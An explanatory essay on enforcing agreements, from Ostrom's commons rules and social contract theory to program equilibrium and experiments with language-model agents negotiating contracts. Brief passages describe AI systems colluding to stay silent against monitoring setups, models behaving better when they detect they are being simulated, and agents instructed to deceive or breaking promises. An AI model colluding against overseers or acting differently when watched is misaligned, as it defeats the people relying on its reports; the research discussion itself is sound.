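- **Graduated sanctions.** The first penalty is very small and later ones grow. A small fine shows a user who made a mistake, or had one bad harvest, that others are watching, without driving him out of the group. Ostrom's team found no resource users who relied on the "grim trigger" of game theory, which ends cooperation permanently after a single breach.
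- **The right to change the rules.** Most people who live under the rules can take part in making and modifying them. They usually know the resource better than an official does, and they can correct a rule that stops working before people start to ignore it.

A review of over 100 later studies found that about two-thirds of them supported Ostrom's principles. This evidence is correlational, and groups that get on well may simply find it easier to adopt all of the principles. Ostrom also acknowledged that many groups fail. But her findings undermine Hobbes's assumption that whoever enforces the rules must stand above the people who follow them. Users do still need the state to recognise their right to make rules.

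### What a contract adds to enforcement

Enforcement explains why people comply, but not why they ought to or whether the rules are fair. Philosophers have used the idea of a social contract to answer those questions too, but they disagree about whether anyone must actually have agreed to such a contract.

David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), denied that most people had consented to their government. He argued that nearly all governments began in conquest or usurpation, and that an ancestor's promise would not bind the living anyway. Some philosophers argued that people consent by staying in a country. Hume compared this to saying that a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, although he can leave only by jumping into the sea. He added that a contract would explain little even if it existed, because we would still have to explain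 why people should keep their promises. Hume thought people should keep their promises and obey the law for the same reason, which is that society cannot function unless they do.

Hume thought that much cooperation needs no promise. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he describes two men who row a boat together without promising each other anything. This is a convention, a regularity that each follows because the other does. It works because neither gets anywhere by rowing alone. The riders on Scott and colleagues' bicycle are in a harder position, because each does better by coasting while the others pedal.

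David Gauthier tried to solve this harder problem in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) without assuming that anyone cares about anyone else. His agents bargain over what cooperation produces. Each measures its concession as a share of the most it could have claimed, and they choose the division that minimises the largest of these shares. Gauthier then argues that it is rational to become a "constrained maximiser", who keeps such bargains with others disposed to do the same.

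Suppose two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, while a cheat gets 5 from a cooperator and leaves it with 0. Half of the population are constrained maximisers and half are cheats. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other 80% of the time, and otherwise neither cooperates. If cheats fool them 20% of the time, constrained maximisers average 1.7 and cheats average 1.4. If cheats fool them 40% of the time, the averages are 1.6 and 1.8, so cheats do better. Gauthier's argument therefore works only if agents can read each other fairly well. He accepted that it also gives no protection to those who have nothing to bargain with.

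In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls removes bargaining power by asking what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, wealth or social position. He argues that they would choose equal basic liberties, and would allow inequalities only if positions were open to all on fair terms and the worst off benefited. They would also have to consider whether they could honour the agreement if they turned out to be the worst off.

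The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is not a contract, so it cannot bind anyone as a promise does. Rawls's test can still show whether a rule is fair. For example, the owners of several trading agents could ask which rules they would accept if they didn't know which agent would be theirs. But an agent that broke those rules would have broken its word only if it, or someone with authority to commit it, had actually agreed to them.

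### Whether the comparison with people holds

People who keep agreements usually have stable identities, have something to lose, expect to need each other again, and can detect and punish cheats. Artificial agents may lack all four conditions. A convention like the one between Hume's two rowers could survive without them, because each agent does better by following it as long as the others do. Agreements to protect a shared resource are more vulnerable, because an agent can gain by taking more than its share while the others comply.

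A villager who breaks a rule remains the same person afterwards, but it is not obvious what makes an artificial agent the same agent over time. It could be the underlying model, the running copy, the account or the owner. An operator can delete a copy that has been caught and start another, or replace the model behind an account without changing its name. Graduated sanctions then stop working. If the fines for a first, second and third offence are 1, 5 and 20 units, a cheat that returns under a new name each time never pays more than 1 unit per offence. Voting on the rules also fails if one owner can have a hundred copies vote.

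A designer can reduce the problem by tying every account to a verified owner and keeping a permanent record of what the account does. The group can then hold the owner to the commitment even when the model changes, much as a company still owes its debts after its staff change. But a new model behind an old account inherits an agreement it never made, so it is in the position of Hume's passenger unless the group lets it leave or asks it to agree again.

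Fines deter people because people want to keep their money. A fine deters a program only if its designer or its training has made losses affect its choices. Otherwise, the fine can work only through the program's owner. The group could require a deposit from each member, but then it could take no more than the deposit. If the group detects one breach in sixteen, a deposit of 160 units deters only cheating that gains less than 10. If the owner pays, the owner also has the motive to make the agent comply. The agents would then be carrying out a commitment among their owners, which would be effective but would be weak evidence that the agents govern themselves.

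Words may also have less effect on programs than on people. Janssen, Lee and Tyson list five possible reasons why talk helps people cooperate: it creates a group identity, helps them understand the problem, shows who is cooperative, lets them voice commitments, and establishes norms. Talk could help any program that can read a plan to understand the problem better. It may not show which agents are cooperative, because an owner can instruct an agent to sound trustworthy. A rebuke would have no effect on a program with a fixed rule, but it might affect a language model. Researchers can study this in simulated fisheries run by language models.

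The prospect of future dealings can hold an agreement together without fines. Take the illustrative pool again, and suppose the members stop cooperating for good as soon as anyone cheats, so that each invests 8 tokens from then on. With 10 tokens, a cheat can gain about 36 cents once but loses about 25 cents in every later round. Cheating does not pay if there is always at least a 59% chance of another round. With 25 tokens, a cheat can gain about 62 cents, and the chance has to be at least 72%. (Real users are more forgiving than this, but they too have less reason to cooperate if they are about to leave.)

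An agent that runs for one task and then disappears has no chance of another round. A designer could program it to care about later rounds even if other copies will play them. That is easier than making a person patient, but the other members would have to trust the operator not to reprogram the agent. A deposit that the agent loses if it cheats could take the place of future rounds as a reason to cooperate, if someone reliable held the deposit. Without either, neither Ostrom's field results nor the theory of repeated games gives a reason to expect the agreement to last.

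Artificial agents may have an advantage in detecting rule-breaking, because a shared platform can record every action, whereas a fisherman can hide part of his catch. Janssen (2013), in *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons*, found that groups who could talk had more difficulty developing effective rules when they had less information about one another. But participants with more information depleted the resource faster in the first round. A platform's record covers only what happens on the platform, and fast agents could exhaust a shared resource before a human read the record.

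Punishment takes power as well as evidence. Hobbes assumed that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with help. Hume thought that if we lived among creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment, we would owe them kindness but not justice. Artificial agents can differ far more in speed, money and computing power than villagers differ in strength. If one member can ignore any penalty the others impose, they can detect its cheating by monitoring it but can't deter it. They would need an outside enforcer, such as the operator of the platform, to fill the role of Hobbes's sovereign.

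Gauthier's solution depends less on punishment, because his agents refuse to deal with those they recognise as cheats. People have to judge whether someone is a cheat from their manner and past conduct, and they often get it wrong. A program's owner can publish its code, so other programs can examine how it will respond before deciding whether to cooperate.

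## Programs that read each other's code before they act

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagines two programmers who must each decide whether to open their private disk space to the public. Each does best if only the other opens their space, but both prefer opening together to staying closed together. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest social dilemma. In the version below, A's payoff comes first.

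| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets 1 more by defecting, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Two owners who choose separately will therefore both defect and get 1 each.

Suppose each owner submits a program instead of an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". The owners can't change their programs after submitting them. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither owner could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same.

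### Cooperating only with a copy

Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. (Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had each described such a program in the 1980s.) If A and B both submit it, the texts match and both programs cooperate.

1. Each program compares the other's text with its own, finds a match and cooperates. Both owners get 2.
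2. If B's owner submitted anything else, A's program would find a mismatch and defect.
3. Against a defector, B's new program could get 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Both are worse than 2, so B's owner has no reason to switch. The same reasoning applies to A's owner.

This binds the owners in two ways. Before they submit their programs, they have nothing to gain from a breach, and afterwards they can't commit one because the programs run without them. The punishment also comes in the same move as the breach. The owners don't need the monitors, fines or future dealings that Ostrom's irrigators relied on.

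The arrangement is weaker as a normative commitment. A's program resembles the readiness that Gilbert requires of each party to a joint commitment, since it leads to cooperation only if the other side matches it. But an owner who submits a program that defects has promised nothing, so A's owner has no grounds for complaint unless the two agreed beforehand on what to submit. Reading code also doesn't guarantee cooperation. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium too, because no program can earn more than 1 against either of them.

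In practice the owners would need to talk first, because a single changed character makes the copy-matching program fail. If A's owner types an extra space, both programs find a mismatch and defect, although both owners wanted to cooperate. Adding a comment has the same effect, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. So does rewording the rule as "defect if the texts differ, otherwise cooperate".

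A looser test is easier to fool. In the podcast interview *49* (AXRP, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld recalls a tournament from around 2014 in which some programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. He thinks the winning program contained those words but defected.

### Cooperating on proof

A better program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its owner wrote it. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study one called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system never proves anything false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it never gets 0.

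It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to go round in a circle. They do in fact cooperate, by an argument that *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also sets out:

1. Let P be the claim that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. FairBot's code makes it cooperate if a proof of P exists. The proof system can establish this from the code, so it proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
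3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, states that a system containing ordinary arithmetic that proves "if P is provable, then P is true" also proves P itself.
4. A proof of P therefore exists. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The default action matters a great deal. Two programs that each cooperate unless they can prove the other will defect end up defecting against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. A proof of defection would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

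No real computer can search through every possible proof. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* therefore proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and two FairBots with a high enough limit still cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since set out the theory of these limited programs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

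FairBots can cooperate even if their owners wrote them in different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues see a different fault in FairBot. It also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Their PrudentBot adds a second test, cooperating only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. This makes PrudentBot better for its owner but worse at protecting a shared good, since it exploits any program that cannot retaliate, much as Gauthier's bargainers owed nothing to people who had nothing to offer.

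### Cooperating after a simulation

A program can run the other program to see what it does, which seems simpler than proving something about it. However, if A's program runs B's and B's runs A's, neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this endless loop with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action.

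When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without simulating its opponent. The simulation that started it copies that choice, and so on back to the original programs, so both cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to "tit for tat", a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

The randomness slightly lowers the payoff of Oesterheld's program when the other program always defects. With probability ε, Oesterheld's program cooperates and gets 0. Otherwise it detects the defection, defects too and gets 1, so its average payoff is 1 − ε. The defector gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 2ε. If ε is 0.05, Oesterheld's program averages 0.95 and the defector averages 1.10.

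The defector would have got 2 by cooperating, so defecting is better only if ε is above one half. An owner could shrink the loss by making ε smaller, but this lengthens the chain of simulations, which contains an average of 1/ε programs, or 20 when ε is 0.05 and 100 when it is 0.01.

Owners who have never spoken might choose different methods. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) proves that the simulating program and the proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other. The copy-matching program cooperates with neither. PrudentBot can also cooperate with both the simulating program and FairBot after a small adjustment for the simulating program's randomness. This compatibility is a considerable improvement because it lets two owners rely on each other without first agreeing on a program's text.

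### What conditional commitments can hold in place

Programs are one example of commitment devices, as *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) uses the term. Each player chooses a device, which then selects that player's action based on the other player's device. Other examples are a lawyer who is flexible only with other flexible lawyers and a shop's advertisement promising to match any advertised price.

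A commitment device has to respond to the other device rather than to the action it produces. If two shops each promise to charge $50 less than whatever the other charges, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. But both shops can keep a promise to charge $50 less than the price printed in the other's advertisement.

The theorem covers every two-player game with a finite number of actions. In any such game, some set of devices can sustain, as an equilibrium, any result the players could reach together, including by tossing a coin. The only condition is that each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the other tried to keep its payoff low. The devices are voluntary, so each player can still choose to play without one.

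In our prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure 1. Cooperation at 2 each is therefore an equilibrium, but so are much worse arrangements. For example, A and B could both cooperate half the time, and A could defect while B cooperates the other half. A would average 2.5 and B would average 1, which is no more than B gets when both defect. B could not gain by leaving this arrangement, because A's device would then defect every time.

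The devices can even produce the coin toss without an outsider. Each device can supply a random number between 0 and 1. The two devices then add the numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point, so neither player can bias the result alone.

The theorem thus shows how much such commitments can enforce, but not which ones to choose. Kalai and colleagues compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. The buyer and seller are unlikely to do so without talking first. Whether they pick a fair contract depends on how they bargain, so the questions that Gauthier and Rawls raised apply here too.

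### Three or more programs

Copy-matching works for any number of players. Tennenholtz describes a program that checks every other player's text and, if exactly one differs, joins the rest in punishing that player. The eight riders from the earlier example could all submit this program, but a stray space in one rider's file would make the other seven programs punish that rider.

Simulation is less sensitive to differences in spacing in the code but harder to extend to a group. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, identify two obstacles. One is that the process may never end with three players. Each program simulates the other two with probability 1 − ε, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is 0.05, the tenth level contains about 600 simulations on average.

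A program could instead simulate one opponent chosen at random, but the simulation may not show which program to punish. Suppose program 2 defects in program 1's simulation. Program 2 may have defected without provocation, or it may have been punishing program 3 for defecting in program 2's own simulation.

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program uses the list to work out how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game have already taken place. It acts immediately if this is the first round, and otherwise simulates everyone in all the earlier rounds to find out who defected first. Many of these simulations are duplicates, so a program can store the results instead of repeating them. These programs can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than the lowest payoff the others could hold it to.

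Some agreements fail when programs don't share random numbers. In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. If only one defects, that pirate gets 14 and the others get nothing, unless both of them hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. A pirate's program that defects at random three times in four can average more than 10.6, however the other two respond. The other two programs simulate it with their own random numbers, so each predicts a defection about as often as one happens, but not on the same occasions. Often only one of them hires a lawyer, which has no effect.

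The riders' problem is easier than the pirates'. Cooper and colleagues show that programs can do without shared random numbers when each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. The bike meets this condition because each rider who pedals adds 1 unit to everyone's total whatever the others do. In principle, eight simulating programs could keep one another pedalling if each could run the other seven and none depended on facts that only its owner knew. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends the method to programs that hold private information and can reveal it conditionally.

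### Language models that write the programs

Until recently, people wrote nearly all of these programs by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could read and write them. They first showed models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code had no comments or informative class names, and 84% of the time when random strings replaced every name.

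Whether 88% is enough depends on the payoffs. Suppose each program judges its opponent correctly with probability a, and cooperates only with those it judges to be cooperative. In our prisoner's dilemma, two such programs average 1 + a each, while a defector who meets one averages 3 − 2a. Reading code therefore supports cooperation if a is above two thirds. At 88% the averages are 1.88 and 1.24, a comfortable margin. But an owner who stood to gain from being misread would try to mislead the reader, which the people who wrote the 239 strategies were not trying to do.

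In the second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played ten rounds against each other. Each agent then saw its opponent's code and wrote a new program, for ten programs in all. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two kinds. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

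Programs used their opponent's code most in the first of the ten versions. After that they relied mainly on the opponent's past moves, and in the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple variants of tit for tat. Since tit for tat works without access to anyone's code, these results are weak evidence that code-reading kept the agents cooperating. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier experiment in which agents that learned by trial and error did not come to cooperate, even though they were transparent to each other.

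They then used the average payoffs to model a population in which the more successful kinds of agent spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a second game, where players collected coins on a grid and could take their opponent's coins, the plain payoff maximisers came to dominate the population.

In this experiment, a program could not depart from its code during a game, but the agent that wrote it could replace it before the next one. Either agent could therefore end the commitment on its own after any game.

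### Checking that an agent is what it declares

Having a model write a short program avoids the serious problem that the model itself is not a readable program, because its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights. Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about a large neural network's output may be difficult or impossible, in which case FairBot would defect against it. Comparing two files of weights is easy, but a match shows only that the models are the same, not that they are trustworthy.

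Simulation is more promising because it doesn't require anyone to understand the weights. However, the owner would have to let a competitor run the model with its prompts, and the simulation would have to look exactly like the real decision. Cooper and colleagues design their programs so that a simulated program cannot detect that it is being simulated, but a language model might detect a difference and behave better in the simulation than in the real decision.

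Agents will more often have only partial information about each other, such as answers to test questions or the name of the model family. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for which program it faces. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency increased both how much cooperation could last and how much spread through a population.

They regard this as a danger as well as a benefit. Transparency helps a group bind itself whether or not the group's aims benefit anyone else. Some safety methods, for example, have one AI system report on another. If both systems would rather stay silent, their cooperation is collusion against the people who rely on the reports. A designer might therefore want to limit what such agents can learn about each other.

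All of this assumes that the code an owner shows is the code that runs. Tennenholtz could assume this because a single computer both compares the programs and runs them. If each owner runs its own program, B's owner has an incentive to show A the copy-matching program but run one that defects, because that earns 3 instead of 2 if A cooperates. Suppose A believes that B will run the program it shows with probability h. Cooperating then gives A an average of 2h, while defecting openly gives it 1, so A should cooperate only if h is at least one half. Kalai and colleagues left open what players can achieve with devices that others cannot fully observe.

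A trusted platform could hold the programs and run them itself. It would have to check more than the main file, because a short, trustworthy-looking program might leave its decision to a language model on another server. The owner could then change the model without changing the program's text. The platform would also have to block updates between the inspection and the action. For short programs, a blockchain can do much of this by running published code on many computers.

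Each of these arrangements again requires the agents to trust an outside party, though one with a narrower task than Hobbes's sovereign. It only has to run the right file, and the programs carry out any punishment. Owners who want to keep their code private can use a contract that attaches payments to actions, since its enforcer needs to see only what the agents did.

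## Contracts between language-model agents

A payment contract leaves each agent free to choose its actions but changes what it earns from them. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared such contracts with three other ways of getting language models to cooperate. They used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasons before answering. They told every model to maximise its own points.

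The models played four social dilemmas. One was the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the disk-space example. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each seller earns that amount. Otherwise the seller with the lower price earns that price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2. Both would earn $5 by naming $5, but either could earn $6 by undercutting to $4, and they have the same reason to keep undercutting until both name $2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to put more money into a partner's business, and the partner decides whether to share the returns. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to pay into a common pot.

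The newer models defected almost every time when they played these games once with no help. Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and they see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players get new partners each round and see each partner's record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
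- **Mediation:** players can delegate their move to a mediator, a third party that acts for them by a plan announced in advance.
- **Contract:** players can sign an agreement that attaches a payment to each action.

The models themselves wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts. Each model proposed one, then marked every proposal it approved of. The proposal with the most approvals won, and a random draw settled ties. A mediator's plan specified which action the mediator would take for each possible number of delegating players. A contract set how much a player would receive from the others, or pay them, for each action. After the vote, each model decided for itself whether to delegate or sign.

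A good mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If both delegate, each gets 2. If only one delegates, the other can defect but gets only 1, because the mediator defects too. A mediator that cooperated for anyone who delegated would give the other player a reason to stay out, defect and get 3. The first mediator works much like the copy-matching program, except that the players share a single plan and a third party carries it out.

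### What the mechanisms can do and what they did

Theorem 1 in *CoopEval* applies to any game with an outcome that is better for every player than a Nash equilibrium, which is an outcome where no player gains by changing its action alone. Mediation and contracts can each give the players the payoffs of the better outcome without ever giving any player a reason to depart from its strategy. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation can do the same if another round is likely enough, and an 80% chance is enough for these four games.

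In the proof for contracts, each player who takes the agreed action collects a large sum from each of the others. This makes the agreed action the best choice whatever the others do, and the payments cancel out when everyone takes it. In equilibrium, the players all propose this contract, approve no other, and sign it. If another contract wins, they reject it and defect. The theorem does not rule out bad results, because it is also an equilibrium for everyone to refuse to sign and then defect.

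The next table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. A score of 0% means they earned as much as if everyone had defected, and 100% means they earned as much as if everyone had cooperated. In the mixed population, every model plays with every other. In the selection column, the population starts with equal shares of the six models, and those that earn more spread over 1,000 steps.

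| Mechanism | Mixed population | After selection | Average points in the public goods game, mixed population |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% | 1.02 |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% | 1.17 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | – | 1.09 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | – | 1.05 |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% | 1.24 |
| Contract | 80% | 100% | 1.44 |

(Tewolde and colleagues could not run the selection model for reputation, where partners keep changing.)

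Contracts did best in the mixed population, although they have no advantage over mediation under the theorem. Much of the difference came from GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which often failed to delegate to a good mediator. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that one action was best but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Contracts were easier for the models because the best action was usually obvious once everyone had signed, and one well-designed proposal was often enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good as defecting in every case.

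Selection closed the gap between mediation and contracts because models that cooperated badly became less common. The models themselves didn't learn, so the figures describe what might happen if owners switched to whichever model earned the most. They don't show that a given model would become more cooperative. Without a mechanism, selection instead drove out GPT-4o, the one model that still cooperated fairly often.

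Reputation was surprisingly ineffective at promoting cooperation. Models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. Agents that run on similar models and meet many strangers may therefore need something stronger than reputation.

### Why a contract may need every signature

In the public goods game, each of the three players has 1 point and either keeps it or puts it in the pot. The pot grows by half and the players share it equally, so each contributed point returns 0.5 to every player, including the one who gave it up.

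| Number who contribute | Each contributor earns | Each defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | – | 1 |

A player earns 0.5 more by defecting, whatever the other two do. A contract can reverse this by making each defector pay the other players a penalty of more than 0.5. The smallest penalty that *CoopEval* allows is 1 point, because payments must be whole numbers. With that penalty, a lone defector would earn 2 − 1 = 1, instead of the 1.5 it would have earned by contributing. The two contributors would split the penalty and earn 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 each, the same as if all three had contributed.

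Suppose, however, that the contract binds only the players who sign it. If two sign, they both contribute and earn 1 each, no more than they would have earned without one. The third player earns 2, compared with 1.5 if it had also signed, so each player does best when only the other two sign.

Tewolde and colleagues avoid this problem by having the contract take effect only if all three sign. A player who refuses keeps the contract from taking effect and earns 1, so it does better to sign and earn 1.5. Gilbert's joint commitments have a similar structure, since nobody is committed until everyone has expressed readiness.

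The drawback of this rule is that every player has a veto. If each player independently signs with a probability of 95%, three players all sign 86% of the time, but eight do so only 66% of the time. A player could also refuse to sign until the others paid it. A larger group can set a lower threshold if some of its members could profit without the rest. If only four of the eight riders on the bicycle pedalled, each of the four would get 4 − 3 = 1, which is better than 0. The four who coasted would get 4 each, so the riders would still disagree over who had to sign.

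A veto also doesn't protect an agent or its owner if the agent signs a bad contract. With contracts in place, Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 points in the public goods game, and Claude averaged 0.85, which is less than it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Claude's result varied widely between repetitions, so its average is imprecise, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

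Researchers had earlier tried contracts on agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) reviews several schemes in which such agents pay one another for particular actions or take a share of one another's future rewards. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let one agent propose a contract that any other agent could veto. In one of their games, apples grow only while a river is clean, but agents earn nothing for cleaning it. An agent that wants to eat apples can offer to pay another agent for each polluted square it cleans.

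They proved a stronger result than Theorem 1. If the agents can see everything that happens and can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, the group gets its highest possible total reward in every equilibrium that doesn't depend on threats an agent would not carry out. But the proposer keeps the entire gain. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it could attach a signing fee of 1 to a contract that makes both agents cooperate. The proposer would end up with 3 and the other agent with 1, the same as without a contract. Letting every player propose a contract and vote on the proposals, as in *CoopEval*, should weaken the proposer's advantage.

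### Promises that take time to keep

Each contract in *CoopEval* covers a single simultaneous choice, but many agreements require one side to perform before the other, like the two farmers who harvest one field this week and the other next week. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces a board game called CT-Bench to study what language models do under such agreements.

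Two players start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. To move onto a square, a player must give up a chip of that square's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and 2 green ones, and Blue starts with 14 blue chips and 2 green ones. The start and the goal are green, and the other squares are half red and half blue, so a player may need chips that only the other player has. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who doesn't scores nothing. The shortest route takes six moves, so a player who uses its own chips for all six has 10 of its 16 left and scores 20 + 50 = 70.

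There are 80 boards. On 20 of them, each player can reach the goal alone. On another 20, each needs two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red can finish alone but Blue needs at least one of Red's chips.

In the main version of the game, players can't swap chips directly, so one promises to pay for a number of the other's moves, usually in return for a similar promise. When the time comes, it decides whether to keep the promise. A player loses 5 points for each chip it uses to keep a promise. Wyse and colleagues told the models to be selfish and, in the main experiments, paired each model with a copy of itself.

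They also let the players negotiate a contract before the first move, in one of three forms:

- **Trades in code.** The players agree on which squares each will pay for. Another language model, the judge, turns their agreement into a list that a program can execute, and both players must accept the list. The chip then changes hands automatically when a player moves onto a listed square. A payer who has run out of chips gets a score of 0. Each entry is a small social commitment, in which the payer owes a chip if the other player makes a certain move.
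- **Trades in natural language.** The players negotiate in the same way, but the conversation itself is the contract. Whenever a player wants to move, the judge reads the conversation and decides whether the contract covers that move.
- **Shared points.** Each player agrees to pay the other between 0 and 20 points if it reaches the goal. Nobody promises any chips, but a player who will be paid has a reason to help the other finish.

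The following table shows how often the models broke their promises when they had no contract, and how often both players reached the goal.

| Model | Promises broken, no contract | Both finish, no contract | Both finish, trades in code | Both finish, natural language | Both finish, shared points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 43% | 76% | 55% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 82% | 86% | 65% | 80% |
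| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 95% | 94% | 62% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 71% | 69% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 44% | 80% | 65% | 49% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94% | 26% | 68% | 29% | 28% |
| Average | 32% | 60% | 79% | 57% | 62% |

Trades in code helped GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models a great deal and made little difference to the other three. The count of broken promises includes some by players who had run out of chips, so it isn't a pure measure of bad faith. The count also doesn't predict success very well. Pairs of GPT-4.1 broke fewer promises than pairs of Scout but finished together less often.

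Results also depended on the type of board. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished 61% of the time with no contract, 79% with trades written in code and 46% with trades written in natural language. On boards where only Blue needed help, trades in code raised Blue's average score by 68% and left Red's about the same. The ideal outcome on these boards, in which both players score more than Red or Blue could alone, never occurred without a contract and occurred on at most about one board in ten with contracts.

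Wyse and colleagues also ran a version in which the players could swap chips on the spot. In that version, trades in code raised the players' combined score from 81% to 84% of the maximum, compared with 77% to 89% in the main version. This suggests that the contracts helped mainly by covering the delay between one player's help and the other's.

The value of enforcement was clearer when different models played each other. On boards where each player needed the other, GPT-4.1 averaged 0 points as Red and 3 as Blue against Qwen3-30B without a contract. Qwen3-30B kept none of its 31 promises when GPT-4.1 was Red and 6 of 102 when GPT-4.1 was Blue, while Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all 81 promises it made to GPT-4.1. With trades written in code, GPT-4.1's averages against Qwen3-30B rose to 54 and 49. An agent that cannot choose its partners therefore gains a lot from a contract that does not depend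 on their honesty.

These results come from two-player games. Each pair of models played each board once, except GPT-4.1 in self-play, which played each board five times. The models all date from 2025, and newer ones might negotiate better contracts or find better ways to exploit them.

### What each form of contract leaves open

A contract is incomplete if it leaves open what should happen in some possible situations. All three forms are incomplete, but they have different gaps.

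Code does exactly what the list states, so a mistake in the list becomes a mistake in the contract. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red offered Blue a red chip for a square that was blue. Blue pointed this out, and Red made a new offer that left out a red square on Blue's route. If Blue had accepted, the contract would have been valid, but Blue could not have reached the goal under its terms. Blue noticed this mistake too, and the final contract had each player supply chips for three of the other's squares.

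Even contracts without mistakes often covered too few squares. On boards where each player needed two of the other's chips, contracts covered only about 1.3 squares per player, and the players had to rely on ordinary promises for the rest. They could not renegotiate once the game had begun. A payer that ran out of chips also lost its whole score, even if it had miscounted rather than cheated. Ostrom's irrigators started with small fines partly to avoid punishing mistakes as harshly as cheating.

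Natural language should be more flexible, because a judge can consider what the players meant. Of the 1,155 moves the judge approved under these contracts, it approved only three by mistake, each time confusing a square with one nearby. This check did not cover moves that the judge wrongly refused. The judge's task was also fairly easy, because it only had to decide whether the players had named a particular square. A promise to make a "reasonable effort" would be much harder to interpret, and players who knew that a language model would read their conversation might word it to mislead the judge.

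The natural-language contracts seem to have produced poor results because of how the players used them. Where both players needed help, these contracts covered about as many squares as those in code, but the players then made fewer promises to fill the gaps. They proposed 1.4 further arrangements per game, compared with 3.0 under trades in code. When they declined to trade, their reasoning cited the contract 94% of the time, compared with 74% under trades in code. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on the contract. Players with a contract in code may have relied on it less because they had to approve a short list, which made it easier to see what was missing.

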